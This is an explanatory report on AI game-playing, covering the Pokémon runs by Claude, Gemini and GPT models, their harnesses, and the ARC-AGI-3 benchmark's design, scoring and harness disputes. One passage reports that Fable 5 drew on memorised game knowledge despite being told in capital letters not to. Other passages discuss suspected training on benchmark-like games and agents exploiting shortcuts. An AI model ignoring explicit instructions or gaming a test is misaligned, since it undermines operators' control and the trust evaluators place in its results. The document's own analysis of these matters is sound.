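Systems for harder games needed more human help. DeepMind found that AlphaStar would have had almost no chance of discovering successful strategies in StarCraft II without prior knowledge, so it again trained the system on human games. OpenAI Five used neither human games nor search, but its developers rewarded it for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources, as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues suggest that their approach could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams that can run in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Many games fit that description, but few everyday human activities do.

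Methods have also spread beyond games, according to the companies that built them. IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, credits it with advances in financial modelling, drug discovery and data mining. The chips could only play chess, so IBM mainly carried over its experience in designing computers that examine many possibilities at once. OpenAI used Rapid, the system that trained OpenAI Five, to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. The training took place entirely in simulation, and the skill then worked on a physical hand. This partly meets OpenAI's own standard of real-world use, although the company acknowledged that learning from so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

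The closest link from games to mathematics is AlphaProof, which DeepMind built to prove formal mathematical statements. Hassabis calls it "the most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search. Formal mathematics suits this approach because, as in a game, rules determine which steps are allowed, and a computer can check whether a proof is complete. Together with DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, reached gold-medal standard in 2025 with an approach that Hassabis says AlphaGo inspired.

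The link to algorithm discovery is looser. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches through possible computer code for more efficient algorithms, and found a new way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers central to neural networks. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for the best move, but the comparison is weaker evidence that AlphaEvolve grew out of AlphaGo than a shared algorithm would be. He also describes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a breakthrough that followed from AlphaGo's success. He credits AlphaGo with showing what AI could do in science, but does not say that AlphaFold 2 used self-play or tree search.

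Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes an answer instead of making a move, and receives a reward if, for example, the answer is correct. Hassabis says the latest Gemini models use some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he does not say which, or how much they contribute. Games were not the only source of this approach, since Berner and colleagues noted when describing their Dota work that researchers had already applied reinforcement learning to summarising text. AlphaStar, in turn, used techniques from language modelling.

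Hassabis has an obvious interest in presenting DeepMind's history as a steady path towards general AI, and he was writing to mark AlphaGo's tenth anniversary. But his account of AlphaProof is specific enough to be convincing, and he concedes that DeepMind's scientific systems are "highly specialized". The evidence supports the view that search and learning by trial and error work well beyond games, especially where a computer can check the result. It does not show how much of a modern language model's range of abilities comes from those methods and how much from the enormous variety of text it was trained on.

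### When is a milestone reached?

Researchers also use games to check forecasts about AI. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, asking each to forecast when AI could do some of 32 tasks. One task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The median forecast for the Atari task was a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026.

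When Agent57 beat the human baseline on 57 games in 2020, Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, tried to decide whether that had settled the question. It was surprisingly difficult, although the task had sounded precise:

- The human scores came from professional testers for at least 49 of the games, but it was less clear where the others came from.
- Agent57 did not seem to use game-specific knowledge, but Grace found the phrase ambiguous.
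- Agent57 had played 57 games, while there are hundreds for the Atari 2600 alone.

Grace thought the 57 games were probably representative, because Bellemare and colleagues had drawn most of them at random. She considered whether eight years of research had produced methods suited to these particular games, but thought this unlikely to make much difference. That judgment is the weakest part of her case, since Agent57's developers had designed it to fix failures on specific games in the set. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible, which would be earlier than the median forecast.

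Even if Grace was right, one early milestone is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters were. If their estimates were accurate, about three of the 32 tasks should become feasible by the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. The estimates were also shaky. Only 19 people answered the version of the question that produced the 2021 date. The survey asked half the respondents for the year in which a given chance would be reached and the other half for the chance by a given year. Their answers were inconsistent, with one group giving a 90% chance within 15 years and the other only 60% within 20. Grace recommended waiting for more results before reading much into this one.

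A late milestone would be even harder to interpret. A success shows that the task was feasible, but when nobody succeeds, the task may be too hard or laboratories may have worked on something else. When Grace wrote, it was still unsettled whether the StarCraft milestone had been met, because AlphaStar's result did not exactly match the survey's wording.

Game victories that came earlier than forecast could still be a reason to expect other forecasts to be too cautious, including those about AI doing scientific research or replacing human labour. That inference is stronger for tasks that resemble games. OpenAI's Dota 2 team had expected to need new algorithms for planning over long periods, and was surprised that existing ones were enough with far more computing power and practice. This gave researchers good reason to shorten their forecasts for anything a computer can simulate quickly, but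 much less reason to do so for work in which each attempt takes months and the result is hard to score.

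## What does it show when a language model finishes a well-known game?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar became good at one game by playing it an enormous number of times. A large language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini usually starts a game without that practice. But its training text includes guides to most famous games, so it may have learned a good deal about a game it has never played.

The best-known example is Pokémon, a series of role-playing games that began on Nintendo's Game Boy in 1996. The player explores a world, catches creatures, trains them to fight and wins eight badges before facing the final opponents. In early 2025 Anthropic started streaming its model Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey, who leads the project, said he wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period. Pokémon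 Red suits that purpose because it takes a person about 25 hours to finish but rarely requires quick reactions.

### How the harness works

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs a harness to play a game. Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, published a minimal one of about 800 lines of code. It runs in a loop:

1. The harness takes a screenshot of the game.
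2. It sends the model the screenshot and the model's own notes.
3. The model writes some brief reasoning and names the buttons to press, such as "up" three times and then "A".
4. The harness presses those buttons, waits until the screen stops changing and starts again.

A long game produces far more material than a model can take in at once. After every 20 turns, this harness asks the model to summarise its progress, then deletes the old screenshots. The notes remain, and the model can rewrite them at any time, but a bad note can mislead it for a long time. In an early test, a small model wrote that all movement directions failed and kept acting on that note for more than 1,800 turns.

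Most harnesses offer more help. Qingze Hu examined nine well-known ones and found that some thought to rely on vision also gave the model the player's coordinates as text, taken from the game's memory. Only one gave the model just screenshots. Other harnesses include a tool that walks to a chosen spot, or a second copy of the model that criticises the first one's play. These aids make up for things models do badly, such as telling a wall from a path. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences between systems into five kinds: how the harness describes the game, which tools it offers, how it handles memory, what feedback it gives, and whether the developers trained the model further for the task.

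### The Pokémon runs

The table lists the main public runs. Most of the Claude figures come from *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a 2026 account edited by Julian Bradshaw, and the Gemini and GPT-5 figures come from Karten and colleagues.

| Model | Result | Reported time or steps | Main aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Third badge in Red | About 35,000 actions | Game data as text, navigation tool, critic model |
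| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Finished Blue, May 2025 | 406 hours | Minimap, helpers for routes and boulder puzzles |
| GPT-5 | Finished Red, August 2025 | 6,470 steps | A different harness from Claude's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Stuck near the end of Red | About 200,000 steps to get there | Highlighted floor tiles, labels on objects |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck at the same place | About 30,000 steps to get there | Much the same |
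| Claude Opus 4.7 | Finished Red, May 2026 | No total published | Also zoom, saved screenshots and longer button sequences |
| Claude Fable 5 | Finished FireRed, a remake of Red | None published | Screenshots only, according to Anthropic |

Nobody can rank the models from these figures. Gemini 3 Pro later finished a Pokémon game in 173 hours, but hours depend on how fast a model responds. Step counts aren't comparable either, because a step can be one button press or a long sequence of them. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* argues that other companies' models got significantly more help from their harnesses than Claude did, which makes Claude's run the better test of the model itself. When Gemini passed Claude in 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joked about "Artificial Pokémon Intelligence". BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes a post that already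 acknowledged the two models had different harnesses.

Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is more informative, because their harnesses were similar. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, mostly because it kept mistaking the key card it needed for an unimportant object on the floor. It then spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, a cave late in the game, in about a seventh of the steps Opus 4.5 took. Each model made only one such run, but a gap this large probably reflects a better model.

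Both models got stuck in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.7 could pick out the switches, and it finished the game. According to the 2026 account, it won because of many small improvements, and better vision was the last one needed. One commenter disagreed about the cause, pointing out that Opus 4.6 had sometimes noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, which is more a failure of reasoning than of sight. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches a move for leaving caves. Earlier versions had used that move when they were stuck, which undid their progress.

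Developers have also been removing aids. About two months before Claude's win, Gemini finished Blue without the minimap and the ready-made helpers, although it could still write its own programs to find routes. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had beaten FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness", but it did not publish the number of steps, the number of attempts or the cost.

Qingze Hu tried to reproduce this with the minimal harness and a Chinese translation of the game. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65. Hu concluded that finishing was a question of budget rather than ability. That goes too far, since Opus 4.5 also made steady progress early, then spent most of its run stuck in two buildings. The test does support Anthropic's claim that the model can make progress from screenshots alone.

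### Tests that control the aids

Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of its harness by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Karten and colleagues did this with the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first badge. The game kept running while the model worked out its move, so the model lost time when it responded slowly.

Without a harness, the leading models of the time made effectively no progress. They wandered aimlessly, repeated actions that had failed or got stuck in conversations. The same models also did badly with harnesses built for coding assistants, such as Claude Code, and lost track of where they were in the game. They did make progress with the organisers' own harness, but their speeds varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average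 person took 1 hour 22 minutes and the best human speedrunner 18 minutes. Fable 5's later run suggests that newer models depend less on harnesses.

The fastest entry in the related competition won in 40 minutes with a specialised player that a general language model had helped to build. The language model split the route into smaller goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them with reinforcement learning. The fastest entry in which a language model played the game itself took 1 hour 29 minutes.

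*Orak* (2025) tested models on Pokémon Red using a text description of the game, with and without the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 either way. GPT-4o scored 38.9 with text alone and 41.7 with the picture added, a difference smaller than the variation between its attempts. The text evidently contained nearly all the useful information, so these scores are weak evidence that a model can play from the screen.

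*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used six popular games and a harness with separate aids for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on or off. The accompanying slides, *Lmgame Bench*, report that models struggled to read even simple boards from images, so the harness supplied the boards as text tables or lists of positions. In Super Mario, the harness paused the game while the model responded. The model could correctly describe a plan to jump over a pipe and still choose the wrong jump.

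It is less clear what general ability these scores reflect. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' results in Pokémon battles with their scores on standard benchmarks. Two underlying factors explain 91% of the variation in the standard scores but only 27% of the variation in the battle results. They see this as a reason to use Pokémon, because it measures something other tests miss, but it also makes a battle score poor evidence about a model's other abilities. However, the sample is small, and the closest single benchmark had a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.77 with the battle results. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that scores in individual games corresponded to core abilities of language models. They also report that training a model on two puzzle games, Sokoban and Tetris, improved it at a range of other tasks. The choice of games may explain part of the disagreement, since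 Sokoban is a planning puzzle with nothing hidden, while in a Pokémon battle part of the opponent's team is hidden.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Another approach is to have the models play each other. Google DeepMind launched Game Arena in 2025 with Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Game Arena began with chess, and in February 2026 it added poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through conversation. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf.

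Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, calls the platform "independent", but Google owns Kaggle and made the leading models. The rules of chess determine who wins, so Google's involvement matters less for the results than for the choice of games, settings and models, and for when Google publicises a ranking.

The ratings compare language models with one another, so a model ranked first in chess may still play worse than Stockfish or a grandmaster. An advantage of this format is that the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Another is that memorised openings help only until the game reaches a position that no guide covers.

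Kelly also writes that the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", as people do, and that their written reasoning refers to familiar ideas such as king safety. That reasoning is weak evidence of how they choose moves, because such phrases are common in chess books and a model can produce them without basing its move on them.

### What the guides contribute

Contamination is hard to avoid with a game as famous as Pokémon Red. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Claude and Gemini both regularly used memorised facts, such as roughly where a dungeon's exit is. An early Gemini run got much further than a Claude model of the time because Gemini had memorised the way out of one city.

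Qingze Hu found clearer evidence in Fable 5's notes that the model was using memorised knowledge of Pokémon. At turn 78, it wrote that it would have to fetch an item called Oak's Parcel. The parcel's name did not appear in the game until turn 219, so the model could not have read it on the screen. The notes also used the English names of towns and characters, although the on-screen text was in Chinese. The model had been told, in capital letters, not to rely on memorised knowledge of the game.

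The same model and harness then tried Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. In 763 turns and three attempts, the model never got past the first road. Qingze Hu concluded that it plays well where its memory of the game is detailed. That is plausible, but it rests on one short test of each game, and models have also got stuck for far longer in Pokémon Red.

Recall cannot fully explain these results. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could both draw on guides to Pokémon Red, but one needed about seven times as many steps as the other to reach Victory Road. Models also seem to have memorised little about how to solve individual puzzles. Karten and colleagues argue that using what a model has read about Pokémon to make thousands of sensible decisions is a different skill from recalling it. Models' failures without a harness support this view.

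Memorised knowledge can mislead a model. In one city in Pokémon Red, every model at first confused the shop with the building where the player heals creatures, because later Pokémon games colour the roofs differently. Qingze Hu proposes testing for this by giving models a version of the game with an altered map, where the guides would be wrong.

A finished game therefore reflects at least three things: what the model remembers, how well it plans and reads the screen, and how much work the harness builder has done for it. The builder's contribution may become easier to separate from the other two. *Continual Harness* (2026), a paper by researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind, describes a harness that improves itself during play without a human developer.

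### Learning a new game as fast as a person

Togelius and his colleagues put the case against reading too much into such results in a 2026 paper. They write that a language model facing a game it has not seen meets "almost certain failure", as Popular Science quotes them. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons, which differ by type of system:

- Reinforcement learning agents have the weaknesses that Atari researchers found: they learn slowly and cope badly with small changes to a game.
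- Programs that plan ahead need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games do not provide.
- Language models train mostly on text rather than on sequences of game situations and actions, and have no good way to build up knowledge over a long period of play. Where they do succeed at famous games, they often depend on aids made for that game.

The paper's standard for general game playing is learning a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The paper says researchers are "nowhere near solving" this and are not seriously attempting it. Togelius was blunter about language models in an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, after updating an older game benchmark for them: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." He had also worked with Li, Lin and colleagues on *GVGAI-LLM*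 (2025), a benchmark of simple arcade games. It describes each game in a short formal language, so researchers can keep writing new games and levels that no model has practised.

The paper appeared before September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, though how close depended on the harness. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* describes the test as 135 puzzle games, 110 of them hidden from the public. "Almost certain failure" therefore no longer describes how language models do on short, unfamiliar puzzle games. The result also weakens the claim that they cannot build up knowledge as they play, at least over a short game.

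Finishing a well-known game does not show that a language model meets the standard of learning popular commercial games as quickly as people do. Those games can last dozens of hours, require quick reactions and leave players to choose their own goals. People also learn to play them from the screen, while the game keeps running.

Togelius and his colleagues argue that AI does well at programming because programming is a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback from tests. This suggests that a model that programs well could write a program to play a new game, watch it fail and revise it between attempts. The program could then react quickly without waiting for the model. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a paper from November, compares this approach with having the model choose every action during play, and leaves open which makes better use of a few attempts.

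## What did the 2026 tests on unfamiliar games show?

A model cannot have read a guide to an unpublished game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, built ARC-AGI-3 on this idea and released it on 25 March 2026. The benchmark has 135 handmade games, and ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says players get "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The best models scored below 1% that month, and one of them scored 100% in November.

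### How the games work

Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The player has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. In one game, the player turns a bucket and dips it to reproduce a target picture. Another is a maze with guards and patrols. The games have codes such as cd82 and tu93 because a descriptive name might give the goal away.

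The designers assumed that players had only what the ARC Prize Foundation calls core knowledge. Players need to expect that objects persist and can collide, that some things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They also need basic geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, so a model can use much less of what it learned from text. Leaving these out probably affects people less, since Dubey and colleagues found that players relied more on general expectations about objects than on knowing what a key is for.

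To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. The designers also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the first level of each game, which is deliberately easy.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are held out, and they are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The foundation uses 55 of them to test commercial models. Those models run on the companies' own computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The foundation keeps the remaining 55 for its annual competition.

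ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for those games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. By late July 2026, its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers post their own results, listed several harnesses with scores between 99% and 100% on the public games.

### How the scoring works

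ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how many moves a player needs to finish a level, compared with a human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count. The score for a level is:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. The foundation squared the ratio to separate near-human play from play that takes twice as many moves, which would otherwise score 50%.

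At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in April 2026 the foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky run could set the old baseline. The old cap also meant that a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could still finish below 100% because of one poor level. The foundation estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

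The median covers only the people who finished the level. The paper describes 115% as the highest possible level score, though its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. A player who finishes only the first four levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or 48%, however few moves they use. The final score is the average over all the games.

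Very different players can therefore get the same total. A model that finishes every level of every game in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%. So does a model that matches the baseline on every level of a quarter of the games and finishes no levels in the rest.

The foundation stops a model that has used five times the median number of moves on a level, to save money. It considers the effect negligible because finishing a level that slowly would earn less than 4%. But players must complete the levels in order, so the limit also prevents the model from reaching later levels it might have played well.

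### What "humans score 100%" means

The launch announcement included the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 0.26% is an action-efficiency score, while the 100% means that people could solve all of the games.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, who had no special training, on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two out of about ten people finished every level. The designers revised or left out games that too few people solved, so the 100% figure follows from how they chose the games.

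People made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and finished the game in 145 of them, or about 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The hidden games are harder, so the completion rate on those was probably lower.

An ordinary first-time player, scored the same way as a model, would get far less than 100%. OpenAI estimated the average tester's score on the public games at 48% in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had a motive to stress how hard the games are for people, because its own model had scored 38.3%, but its estimate fits the completion rate. The estimate also contradicts a common impression of the benchmark, such as Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%.

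A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than the typical person tested. A score below 1% in March was still very poor, because the average person tested scored far higher.

### Why the early models failed

The foundation records every move, along with the model's written reasoning where the developer makes it available. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis covered 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the hidden games.

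The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the bucket by its fourth move, and had seen another action dip the bucket by its sixth. It never combined the two actions to copy the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout. In Pokémon, by contrast, memorised knowledge mostly helped.

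Models sometimes won a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves by acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, which was good enough for that level. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets until the run ended.

Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly, and the theory was often wrong, while GPT-5.5 came up with the right idea more often but did not commit to it. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because the standard test did not return its reasoning, so the foundation had to rerun the test in a mode that prompted the model to explain itself.

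### The dispute over memory

GPT-5.6 Sol scored a record 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI, whose models were by then solving open problems in mathematics, examined the runs and found a different explanation for some of the poor play. After every move, the official harness deleted the private reasoning that the model writes before it responds, so the model could see only its past moves and the short notes it had written with them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. One screen takes up about 4,100 characters, so the model could see at most about 40 screens.

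OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

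The foundation used a bare harness because it had concluded that scores from a harness built by people who know the games largely reflect those people's skill. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

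Keeping a model's reasoning is a different kind of help because it adds no knowledge of the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet drew the same distinction in his reply, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

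OpenAI's finding also complicates the analysis of the earlier models, because a model that has no record of why it won a level will have trouble learning from the win. But missing records cannot explain all the failures. The harness kept the model's replies, and Opus 4.7 continued to act on its wrong theories.

### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives everything it needs to solve the game but has to choose what to write in its visible notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses the company's own way of managing a long conversation, which for Astra means preserving its private reasoning and using compaction.

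Reasoning effort is a setting for how much private reasoning the model does before it responds. Astra's scores were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no private reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. There was no private reasoning to preserve, so the gain must have come from something else, most likely compaction. Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

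The foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and it now publishes both scores. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems fairer for judging whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. The objection to the Duke harness does not apply to the adapter, because the adapter raised the score across 55 games that its developers had not seen.

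The two scores are easy to mix up. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large increase.

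The next table shows how scores on the hidden games changed over the year. The adapter figures after September come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the last three standard figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
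| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The results list does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the figure is too high to be its standard score.

With the adapter, the benchmark is saturated for the leading models, because models from three companies score within three points of each other. Their scores are still spread out on the standard harness, and in a different order, with Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller models still do badly. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Models evidently find it easier to work out a rule from worked examples than to find one by exploring.

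### Fewer moves than people

Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected that an AI able to solve a game would still need much more exploration than a person. It found instead that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

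This is better evidence of understanding than a high Atari score. Atari agents practised for up to billions of frames and could succeed by exploiting a shortcut, such as tracking the opponent's paddle. Astra played each game for the first time, in levels that random play almost never solves, so it must have worked out most of what mattered within a few dozen moves.

The earlier models drifted between theories, but Astra kept notes on each game in a compact shorthand that recorded where the objects were, what the controls did and what to do next. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for three changes, in order, to two of a game's mechanisms. In a separate test, the foundation used a harness called PRO-LONG that let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own tools. For the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for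 predicting the patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. The foundation counts PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

The comparison with people favours Astra in some ways. The foundation paid testers $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for using few moves, so they had little reason to think hard before each move. They had about 20 minutes per game and typically spent eight on a game they solved. A model can reason at length between moves without affecting its score.

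Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, which is what the benchmark measures, but its reasoning made it much more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

### Training on similar games

Hidden games prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they do not stop a company from training its models on thousands of similar games. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although nobody had mentioned the benchmark or the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers tried to reduce the risk by making the hidden games unlike the public ones.

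The question came up again when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits the model with strong logical reasoning. The foundation tested it only at high effort because time was short. But Opus 5 was also one of the first models Anthropic developed after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older model. Ning thought these results were consistent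 with the model having trained on similar games.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be due to chance, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3. The rise most likely reflects both general improvement and practice on similar puzzles, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed. The same doubt applies to Astra.

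A few results come from outside the puzzle format. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, showed GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training cutoff. The training data could not have included guides to the sequel, but it could have included many guides to the first Slay the Spire, so the result tests transfer between the two games more than learning a game from scratch.

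### The best offline entry

The foundation also runs a yearly competition, ARC Prize, on the 55 fully private games. Developers must publish their systems, and the winning systems run without an internet connection, so they cannot use the large commercial models. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 100%, which nobody has claimed.

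Tufa Labs had also won a preview contest in 2025, with a network trained to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. By June 2026 the lab's entry, called The Duck, used Qwen 3.6, a small open language model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, The Duck treated each game as a programming problem. It turned the state of the game into Python variables, wrote and ran code to examine them, took an action and looked at the result. The lab reported that the model did worse with tools the lab had made by hand than when it could improvise.

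The 72.56% score is not comparable with the commercial models' scores. Competitors play a different set of hidden games and can design everything around this one benchmark, a practice the official leaderboard tries to exclude. The result is weak evidence of how general the system is, but it does show that solving most of these games, which no competitor had seen, no longer takes the computing power of a leading company.

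### After saturation

Around the time of the launch, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In September, the foundation called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but wrote that it was not claiming the model was AGI. It added that it had made clear at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI had been achieved.

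These statements are consistent, though some of the foundation's other language invited a stronger reading. When it published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and models was the evidence that AGI had not arrived, closing the gap removes that evidence but does not prove that AGI has arrived. A system that fails at something ordinary people can do is missing an ability, but one that succeeds may still lack others that the test leaves out.

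The foundation acknowledges that in ARC-AGI-3's games the same action always has the same result and the goal is fixed. The games also involve no language, other people or time pressure, and people who solve one typically take less than ten minutes. A score of 100% is strong evidence that a model can discover the rules of a small, predictable world, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a 25-hour game or a job whose goal changes halfway through.

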